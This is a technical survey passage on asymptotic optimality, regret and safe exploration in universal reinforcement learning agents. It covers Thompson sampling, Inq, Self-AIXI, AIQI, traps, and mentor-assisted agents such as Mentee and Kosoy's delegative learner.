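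This difference matters when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a case in which no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, no matter how the horizon grows. They leave open whether it is also weakly optimal.

The proof must use what the agent learns about its own policy to derive what it would need to know about other policies. As the posterior weights converge, a finite set of candidates, including μ, comes to hold almost all the weight. Let w_min be the smallest weight that any candidate in this set ever has. By on-policy convergence, candidates holding nearly all the weight come to match μ's predictions of the future under the agent's own policy.

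Over the next horizon, the agent follows the optimal policy for any given one of these candidates throughout with probability at least w_min². The weight is squared because the agent may draw a new candidate partway through. Suppose w_min is 0.1, and ρ and μ differ by 0.05 in the probability of some event under one of these optimal policies. Then they differ by at least 0.0005 in the probability of some event under the agent's own policy. On-policy convergence eventually makes a difference of that size very unlikely, so the predictions of ρ and μ must also converge under the optimal policies.

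Write π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in μ and ρ, and suppose that the values of each in the two environments differ by at most e. Then

V*_μ ≤ V^{π_μ}_ρ + e ≤ V*_ρ + e = V^{π_ρ}_ρ + e ≤ V^{π_ρ}_μ + 2e

The best policy for the sampled environment therefore achieves a value within 2e of the optimal value in the true environment. The agent may never identify the true environment, but the ones it samples become interchangeable for choosing a policy.

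Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives ½ per cycle for staying at home. It can also take a step away, for no reward, and from there either turn back or take a second step. In the true environment the second step never leads to a better reward, but in the candidate ν_k it does from cycle k onwards. Taking both steps in cycle t rules out the candidates up to ν_t but not the later ones, so the agent will eventually draw one of those and take both steps again.

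After the first step, the best policy in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent must follow its sample for a whole horizon, so it is certain to take the second step. With geometric discounting, this leaves a gap of at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.024 for γ = 0.95. With probability one, this happens infinitely often, but the expected gap still vanishes because the walks become rarer.

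Thompson sampling explores less widely than BayesExp, because it tries only actions that are optimal in some candidate, however little it knows about the other actions. But it can still explore more than is optimal under its own prior. Suppose a bandit has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.96 and 100 other arms, one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the good one. With γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the safe arm forever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the good one. Even if it spends only one cycle on each, it then needs about 1,200 cycles to make up the lost reward at 0.04 per cycle.

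### Inq and strong optimality

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, but in 2016 it was still unknown whether a random one could be. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one can, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, by constructing the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Its value approaches the optimal value with probability one in every computable environment, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

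Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy except when it explores. Like BayesExp, it explores to gain information, but it decides at random whether to explore. It considers explorations of various lengths and is more likely to undertake those it expects to yield more information.

The 2011 proof does not apply to a random agent that plays down independently in each cycle with a slowly shrinking probability. If this probability is t^(−1/6) in cycle t, the run of six downs that unlocks the higher reward starts in that cycle with probability about 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many such runs with probability one. After five downs by chance, the agent is not committed to a sixth, unlike a Thompson sampler in the middle of its walk, and its value from that point on is as high as at any other time.

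This schedule decays too fast for an environment that unlocks its reward after seven downs. The probability of such a run is about t^(−7/6), which has a finite sum over t, so the agent may never complete one. Inq, which has no schedule fixed in advance, keeps a probability above zero of trying seven downs as long as the run could still teach it something, since the expected information gain then also stays above zero.

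The proof again uses the fact that the prior limits how much information the agent can gain. If the probability of exploring stayed above some fixed level infinitely often, the agent would explore infinitely often and exceed that limit. So this probability goes to zero, and Inq eventually follows its Bayes-optimal policy almost all the time. The probability can go to zero only if no exploration within the horizon is expected to yield much information. The agent's beliefs about all its possible courses of action must then be nearly correct, at least up to its horizon, so the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal.

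A bounded horizon limits how long a decisive test can be. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), a test that begins in cycle 1,000 may have to last until cycle 2,000. If the agent decides again in every cycle whether to continue, even a 99% chance of continuing each time gives it only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing the test. If it commits to the whole test at the start, it has the same problem as Thompson sampling.

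Random exploration can be simpler in smaller classes of environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* acknowledges that the complexity might surprise readers used to simpler methods, but says that information-based exploration is one of the few known ways to learn general environments. It also mentions "optimism", a simpler strategy that is weakly optimal in a restricted set of environments.

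### Tests in grid-worlds

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* includes a survey and experiments in grid-worlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small simulated board. No program can handle the class of all computable environments, so the experiments used much simpler classes of grid-worlds. Cohen and colleagues later compared Inq with weakly optimal agents in grid-worlds. They point out that Inq's exploration method is tractable for manageable classes of environments.

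Such experiments show that the algorithms can run and how they behave in their first cycles, but they can't confirm a guarantee about the limit. BayesExp and Thompson sampling both need a schedule ε_1, ε_2, …, and the theorems constrain only its long-run behaviour. Two schedules that differ only in the first thousand cycles therefore have the same guarantee, but they may produce quite different scores in a thousand-cycle experiment.

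### Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions

Two more recent agents change a different part of AIXI, its search through all future actions and percepts. Most practical systems instead learn from experience which actions are good. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which replaces the search with a prediction of what the agent itself will do.

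Self-AIXI has two mixtures, ξ over environments and ζ over policies. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule on its own past actions. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected value of taking it now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest value. This choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted. It then becomes part of the history from which ζ learns, so the next prediction already includes the improvement.

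Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. On the histories that Self-AIXI produces in any environment of the class, the expected difference between its value in the mixture ξ and the highest possible value in ξ goes to zero. They deliberately did not aim for asymptotic optimality, which AIXI also lacks. Because Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, it depends on its prior over environments as AIXI does.

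The theorem needs two further conditions. First, the class of policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy, with positive prior weight. Then ζ learns to predict the agent's actions, just as ξ learns to predict percepts, and the agent's one-step improvements become negligible. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy", meaning that, on average, the gap in value after the worst possible action is less than 1/γ times the gap after the action taken.

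A small example shows why something like the second condition is necessary. The agent knows its environment perfectly. In a hall, it receives a reward of ½ for each cycle it stays. It can also enter a room, for a reward of 0 in that cycle. In the room, it can press a button for a reward of 1 each cycle or return to the hall for a reward of 0. Let γ = 0.85, and let ζ assign probability 0.9 to the agent leaving at once if it enters the room, and 0.1 to it pressing the button forever.

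Entering is then worth 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.41, which is less than the 0.5 for staying, so the agent stays in the hall. If it were in the room, it would press the button, because even pressing once and then leaving is better than leaving at once. But it never enters, so ζ is never updated on the evidence that would correct the prediction. AIXI would enter and get 0.85. The gap is 0.35 in the hall and about 0.52 in the room, which is 1.48 times as large. The condition requires this ratio to be less than 1.18.

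The agent is wrong about itself, not the world, but its mistake has the same structure as the up/down agent's. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. The environment in this example, a hall and a room, is not exotic, though the prior over policies is badly chosen.

Self-AIXI is also self-optimizing under a condition on ζ, but Catt and colleagues had not yet found interesting classes that meet all the assumptions. In their experiments with small computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

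### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Kim and Lee (2026), removes the mixture over environments. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts only how much reward will follow each action. This makes it "model-free", like many practical learning algorithms. Kim and Lee present it as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

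AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture over possible predictors to assign a probability to each return, given the history and an action. A return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. The agent picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return. This kind of exploration is known as ε-greedy, and *AIXIjs* had counted it among the "ugly heuristics" that BayesExp avoids.

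The return of an action is known only H cycles later, so the predictor's data arrive late. Kim and Lee therefore use N separate mixtures in rotation, where N is at least H. Each mixture makes a prediction once every N cycles, so the result of its last prediction is available by the time it predicts again.

For any tolerance ε > 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability one, the gap to the optimal value eventually stays below any number greater than ε. For γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires an exploration rate τ of at most 0.0005, returns rounded to multiples of 1/2000, a horizon H of 149 cycles and 226 mixtures. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can have such a guarantee for a tolerance below ¼. Their result does not apply to AIQI because its policy is randomized. Since AIQI's exploration rate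 never falls, its gap need not go to zero.

The proof first uses dominance and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to show that the agent's predictions become accurate on its own history. The agent then nearly always picks the action that is best if it continues with its present policy. As the hall and the room show, it could still do badly if its choices were poor in places it never visits.

Random exploration closes this gap. With A actions, every sequence of L actions has a probability of at least (τ/A)^L, so the predictions must also become accurate after any short departure from the agent's usual behaviour. Let δ(h) be the gap to the optimal value after the history h, and δ_1(h) the amount that the agent could gain by changing only its next action. Kim and Lee prove that

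δ(h) ≤ γ · E[δ(h′)] + δ_1(h)

where h′ is the history one cycle later, after a particular action that need not be the agent's own. Applying this L times leaves a term of at most γ^L and a discounted sum of one-step gaps, all of which are small once the predictions are accurate.

The argument gives no practical learning time. In the example, L is 78, so with two actions the proof applies only once the prediction error on the agent's own path is below 10^−281. The threshold is this small because the proof allows for departures that random exploration almost never produces. An actual agent may learn much sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

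AIQI's prior must satisfy a condition that Kim and Lee call a grain of truth, which means that each mixture must give positive weight to the true distribution of returns. This distribution depends on the agent's future actions, which depend on the mixture, so the class of predictors has to contain a description of an agent that uses the same class. The class of computable predictors does not meet this requirement, because the mixture over it is not computable. Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random, so AIQI must be able to break ties at random.

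AIQI learns from the consequences of its own behaviour, and it can fail when another policy has produced the history. It then learns which action is best if that other policy continues to choose the actions that follow. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not self-optimizing for this reason, whereas AIXI is self-optimizing in any class of environments for which a self-optimizing policy exists.

They also repair Self-AIXI. If it acts at random with a small probability τ, the same proof shows that it is asymptotically ε-optimal without the condition of being sensible off-policy, though its own policy must still belong to the class of policies. In the earlier example, the agent would occasionally enter the room and press the button by chance. After enough such visits, ζ would predict the button press, and the agent would enter on purpose.

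### How the guarantees compare

No program, even one with a random number generator, can run an agent that is asymptotically optimal, in any of these senses, in all computable environments. If a program can compute the agent's action probabilities, a computable environment can too, and it can reward whichever of two actions the agent is less likely to take. The agent then has at most about an even chance of a reward in each cycle, while a policy that always takes the rewarded action would receive 1 every time. The last column of the table therefore covers what programs can do in the limit or for smaller classes of environments.

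| agent | what converges | environments | condition on the horizon | computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | average gap to the optimum, with probability one (weak optimality) | all computable, including random ones | grows more slowly than age | a variant is limit computable |
| Thompson sampling | expected gap to the optimum (optimality in mean) | any countable class | none | depends on the class; incomputable for all computable environments |
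| Inq | gap to the optimum, with probability one (strong optimality) | all computable, including random ones | bounded | incomputable; tractable exploration in smaller classes |
| Self-AIXI | expected gap to AIXI's value in the mixture | any countable class, if the agent's policy is in its policy class and sensible off-policy | geometric discounting | incomputable for universal classes; small approximations exist |
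| AIQI | gap to the optimum, up to a tolerance ε, with probability one | any class for which the predictor has a grain of truth | geometric discounting, or weights that fall faster | needs a reflective oracle for the general class; approximations exist |

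## Irreversible mistakes and guarantees without ergodicity (2011–2026)

An agent that has entered an inescapable hell still counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out in 2011 after defining strong and weak asymptotic optimality. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and in hell all policies earn the same reward. They called this unfortunate but seemingly unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. The same problem affects PAC algorithms for finite MDPs, which guarantee that the agent will probably act badly in only a limited number of cycles.

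### Regret

Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the start of its life. The regret of a policy π in an environment μ after m cycles is

R_m(π, μ) = max over π′ of E^π′[ r_1 + … + r_m ] − E^π[ r_1 + … + r_m ]

where E^π is the expectation when π chooses the actions. The rewards are undiscounted. Researchers usually call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than m and its average loss per cycle goes to zero.

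Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a trap. Action a yields a reward of 1 each time until the agent first chooses b, after which it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. Suppose an agent plays a nine times and then tries b. From cycle 11 onwards no policy could do better, so the gap to the optimal value is zero and the agent satisfies even the strong definition in this environment. But its regret is 991 after 1,000 cycles and 999,991 after a million.

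In the mirror image of this environment, b is safe and a is fatal. As with heaven and hell, every policy loses at least half of the rewards on average in one of the two environments, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both.

Kosoy describes two common ways around the problem. One assumes that the environment contains no traps, and the other, episodic learning, divides time into episodes. Some episodic methods return the agent to its starting state after each episode. Others compare it only with the best policy from the position in which earlier episodes left it, so an agent in a trap can still have low regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

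### Recoverable environments

If the true environment lets an agent make up for its mistakes, asymptotic optimality does imply low regret. In their paper on Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues call an environment ν recoverable if

sup over π of | E*[ V*_ν(h_t) ] − E^π[ V*_ν(h_t) ] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here h_t is the history before cycle t. The first expectation is over the histories that the optimal policy for ν produces, and the second is over those that π produces. The condition compares an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning with one that has followed the worst possible policy and switches to the optimal one in cycle t. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future values goes to zero as t grows. In Kosoy's example these values stay at 1 and 0 as t grows, so that environment is not recoverable.

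Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per cycle, another gives nothing, and leaving the poor room takes one cycle. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, an agent in the poor room has an optimal value of 0.95, compared with 1 in the other room. This loss of 0.05 is the same in every cycle, so the environment is not recoverable, even though any mistake takes only one cycle to correct. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the lost cycle's share of the remaining weight falls from about 0.5% in cycle 10,000 to 0.05% in cycle 1,000,000, and the environment is recoverable. More generally, Leike and colleagues note that every weakly communicating, partially observable MDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

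Ergodicity, as Leike and colleagues understand it, requires the agent to return to its starting state under every policy. Recoverability requires only that the optimal policy regain the lost value, and it also makes sense in environments that are not MDPs. A bad environment can still be recoverable. If a machine breaks down for good in cycle 100 whatever the agent does, the environment is recoverable because no policy could have done better.

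The theorem states that a policy has sublinear regret in μ if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, μ is recoverable and the discounting meets three conditions:

- Every cycle has a positive weight.
- The weights decrease over time.
- The effective horizon H_t(ε) becomes negligible compared with t, for every ε.

If some cycles had zero weight, an agent could give up any amount of reward in those cycles without lowering its value. Weights that fluctuate between high and low values allow similar losses in the low-weight cycles. The third condition is needed because an agent whose horizon is proportional to its age may keep exploring for a fixed fraction of its life.

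The proof first uses recoverability to show that the agent's expected discounted value eventually comes close to that of any rival policy followed from the beginning. It then converts discounted losses into undiscounted ones. If the discounted shortfall stays below ε from cycle t_0 onwards, the total shortfall over m cycles is at most

t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε)

For ε = 0.01, t_0 = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, the weights e^(−√t)/√t give a horizon H_m(0.01) of about 9,200 cycles and a bound of about 29,300 rewards, or 2.9% of the maximum. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon is 99 million cycles, and the bound exceeds the number of rewards available. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, because nobody knows t_0 in advance.

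With suitable discounting, Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, even if other environments in the class contain traps. This is an advantage over a Bayes-optimal agent, which can avoid a harmless action forever because its prior gives too much weight to an environment where that action is fatal.

The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the worthless arm of a two-armed bandit in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 rewards in its first million cycles, but at each of those cycles its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum.

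Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 must choose between a reward of ½ in every cycle and a reward of 1 for 20 cycles followed by 0 forever. The agent takes the second option because its normalized discounted value is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the first. After a million cycles, its regret is 499,980. Leike and colleagues attribute such losses to the short-sightedness that discounting produces.

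### Why an optimal learner tries everything

Leike and colleagues also remarked that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since they might contain hidden treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter formalized and proved this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Suppose a robot earns ½ per cycle by doing ordinary work. Next to it is a lever, and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing, so the robot's best policy is to leave the lever alone. Suppose also that a strongly optimal agent controls the robot, pulls the lever seven times, survives and never pulls it again. Another computable environment behaves identically until the eighth pull, then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The agent would receive the same percepts there and would also stop after seven pulls. Its value would stay at ½, while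 one more pull would raise it to 1. This contradicts strong optimality, which requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to vanish in every computable environment.

The same argument applies whatever number replaces seven, so the agent must keep pulling the lever for as long as it can. It survives 100 pulls with probability 0.37 and 1,000 pulls with probability 0.00004. If it stopped, it would be safe in its actual environment but would fail in another that it hasn't ruled out.

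A dangerous act may take several steps, such as walking to a cliff and stepping off. Cohen, Catt and Hutter handle this by induction on the number of steps. If the agent performs the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing the act, and the same contradiction follows from an environment where that last step leads to heaven. Their "Try Everything" lemma therefore covers any computable policy followed for any fixed number of cycles, starting from any situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring.

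The argument needs one assumption about the true environment, called the No Heaven Assumption: with probability one, the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. It is needed because a robot already earning nearly the maximum would have little to gain from a heaven behind the lever. The assumption still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill most of its effective horizon.

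Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an event accessible infinitely often if there are a recognisable situation that recurs forever, a computable policy, a number of cycles k and a probability ε > 0 such that following the policy for k cycles from that situation causes the event with probability greater than ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. They prove that in an environment without heaven, for any given event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability one either cause the event or the event will become inaccessible. If the event stays accessible, the agent makes infinitely many attempts, each with a chance of success greater than ε, and one of them eventually succeeds.

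The title refers to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If this event becomes inaccessible, the agent is "incapacitated". The word fits an advanced agent in the real world, because such an agent must have lost much of what it could normally do if it has no way left to come to harm. It would be odd for a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway. The theorem doesn't depend on an exact definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions.

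For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of cycles, because an agent that has to be optimal only on average can ignore opportunities that become ever rarer. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had left that question open. But it separately states that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma, even if there is an accessible heaven.

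The theorem gives no bound on when the agent will be destroyed. The agent may work usefully for a very long time first, so a designer who needs it for only a million cycles can't use the theorem to predict what will happen in that period. The theorem also doesn't establish whether destruction or incapacity is more likely. It applies to welcome events as well, so an agent that lasts long enough must also make every discovery that remains within its reach. It covers only agents with a guarantee for all computable environments. If an agent's class contains no environment with a heaven behind the lever, the argument doesn't show that the agent must pull the lever.

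### The case for not exploring

The paper recounts how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump, but most people would say he acted sensibly.

A Bayes-optimal agent can weigh such a risk. In the earlier example, "up" always gives ½, while "down" either gives 1 in every cycle or leads to hell. If the agent gives the good possibility a weight of 0.1, trying "down" has a value of 0.1 and staying with "up" has 0.5, so the agent plays "up" forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that AIXI may likewise decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and say that, given their theorem, "this seems like reasonable behavior".

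Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring in some environments shows a defect only if an agent ought to learn every environment, and the theorem on destruction gives a reason to give up that aim. But whether declining to explore is sensible depends on the prior. Under a dogmatic prior, the same calculation makes the agent refuse to play down even when there is no danger. The opposite error is also possible. If the agent gives the good possibility a weight of 0.6, it plays down in its first cycle, despite assigning a 40% probability to spending the rest of its life in hell.

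The agent therefore needs a way to learn about dangers without trying them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of children, whose parents keep their surroundings close to ergodic for years, so that a child may break an arm but not its neck. By the end, the child should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy gives the agent an advisor. In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the result. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and how the advisor behaves in it.

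The advisor need not be good at the task, but must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above a fixed ε. In a bandit problem, where no action does lasting harm, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would be safe, but it would keep losing reward.

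The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling. It draws a hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it, but checks each action first. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The algorithm discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small, so that they cannot make the agent delegate forever.

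In the example with actions a and b, the agent starts with two hypotheses, one in which b is fatal and one in which a is. Neither action is safe under both, so the agent delegates to the advisor, who plays a. A sane advisor would never do this if a were fatal, so the agent rules out the second hypothesis. After this single delegation, the agent plays a on its own and has no regret. Without the advisor, every algorithm had linear regret in one of these two environments.

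Kosoy measures regret with geometric discounting, using a discount factor γ, and normalises it to lie between 0 and 1. The regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If we ignore constants, an agent with a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 10,000 cycles has a regret of at most about 0.1 and typically delegates about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million cycles, its regret is at most about 0.01 and it typically delegates about 100 times.

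However, the regret bound includes a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^12 cycles, even if all the other factors equal 1. The designer must also know the discount factor in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. The hypotheses must include the true environment and the true advisor.

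### Mentee

The agent Mentee, from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, extends the idea to all computable environments. It has one mixture over these environments and another over a mentor's possible policies. It decides when to explore in much the same way as Inq, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions. Otherwise, Mentee follows the policy that is best under its mixture over environments.

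If the horizon is bounded, then with probability one, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit the value of its policy is at least the value of the mentor's. The deferral probability goes to zero because, as with Inq, both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee expects to learn almost nothing more from the mentor, its predictions about both the mentor's policy and its own are nearly correct. Since it chooses whichever policy looks best, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor would.

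The second result compares the two policies on Mentee's own history. If Mentee has entered a trap, the mentor couldn't do better from there, so the guarantee holds trivially. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap because it expects a reward there, as the agent with a weight of 0.6 on the good possibility does in its first cycle.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 in every cycle after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, and it deferred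 to the mentor in only about 7% of cycles.

The other agents had nobody to tell them where the traps were, so the experiment shows more about the value of this information than about which exploration rule is best. The comparison also left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which would have been the natural test of whether declining to explore is enough.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept that letting a supervisor veto dangerous actions is the better solution when the supervisor can recognise them. In complex environments, however, a mentor may be safe only because certain dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated or unfamiliar for the mentor to try. Such a mentor might watch an agent begin one of these sequences without recognising the danger.

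### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also makes the agent cautious when it acts for itself. The agent ranks all environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

Suppose the agent assigns weight 0.9 to an environment where down always gives reward 1 and weight 0.1 to one where down leads to hell. Up gives reward ½ in both. A Bayes-optimal agent plays down, which has an expected value of 0.9. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the first environment and also plays down. With β = 0.95, it considers both, so down has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent plays up.

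An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it too has a mentor. In each cycle the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior. If the mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to 0.

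Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action that the mentor chooses, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. (Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as a product of two factors, which comes to the same thing.) The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The agent's class only has to contain μ_E, which it does if the class covers all environments within certain limits on time and memory and a program can check for E within similar limits.

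As long as E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights never changes. The posterior weight of the true environment μ has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior weight, and until E happens the same is true of μ_E. If 1 − β is smaller than a hundredth of w(μ_E), there is therefore at least a 99% chance that μ_E stays among the environments the agent considers until E happens. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or, if all its options are that bad, asks the mentor.

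The environment μ_E has the same form as the hell in a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter used such a hell to keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy. Here it keeps the agent from causing events that have not happened before, but the mentor can lift this restriction. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive number, so if the mentor causes E and rewards keep arriving, those rewards rule out μ_E, and the agent may cause E itself from then on.

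This caution applies to harmless novelties too. For example, reaching cycle 1,000,000 is an unprecedented event that no action can prevent. If the corresponding μ_E is among the environments considered, every option has a worst-case value of 0 in that cycle, so the agent defers. The proof that such cases occur only finitely often again relies on real rewards never being zero.

The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is 2^−20, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be about 10^−8, so the agent must plan for the worst case among all but a hundred-millionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, and the posterior would then serve as a new prior with much more weight on the truth.

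Even an extremely pessimistic agent does not simply become indistinguishable from its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. For every β below 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an outside observer can eventually tell the two apart. The agent therefore improves on its mentor using only actions that the mentor also takes.

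The guarantee applies to an agent that nobody can run unless its class of environments is very simple. The agent also needs a mentor whom we trust not to cause the catastrophe. The theorem doesn't rule out mistakes by the mentor, or the agent repeating an act that has already happened once without ending its rewards.

### Asking for help without a prior

All three of these agents need a list of hypotheses that contains the truth and must update a posterior over that list. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the prior with an assumption about similarity. In each round, their agent sees an input, such as a patient's condition, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for that input. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs,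 since in reality we see only whether a catastrophe occurred.

The probability of surviving T rounds is the product of the payoffs, so an average loss that shrinks towards zero does not ensure survival. An agent that runs a 0.001 risk of dying in each of 1,000 rounds has a tiny average loss, but its probability of surviving them all is only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. They require this regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

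Their similarity assumption, local generalization, limits the harm of using the mentor's answer for one input x′ on another input x:

| payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Both payoffs are for input x, and L is a constant. This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing fraction of rounds has regret approaching 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

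The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in another. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because L limits how fast the payoff can fall within a section, but the risks accumulate. With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves the agent with roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of survival.

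The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too flexible. The Littlestone and VC dimensions measure flexibility, meaning how freely the policies in a class can assign actions to inputs. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if the inputs come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, works under the same conditions.

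The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in an approximation of the class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It draws a policy according to these weights. If the mentor has chosen that policy's action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm of each one.

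For inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. With n = 1 and a million rounds, this gives a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the regret is still about 0.5, and the agent asks in about 72% of the rounds. For realistic inputs such as images, which consist of thousands of numbers, the guarantee would therefore take astronomically long to become useful, unless a much shorter description of the inputs also satisfies the similarity assumption.

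This model also compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't count the harm done when the agent's actions lead to a situation where all the inputs are bad. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an algorithm can keep both regret and the number of questions sublinear in MDPs with irreversible actions, where the agent has only one life and must earn reward as well as survive.

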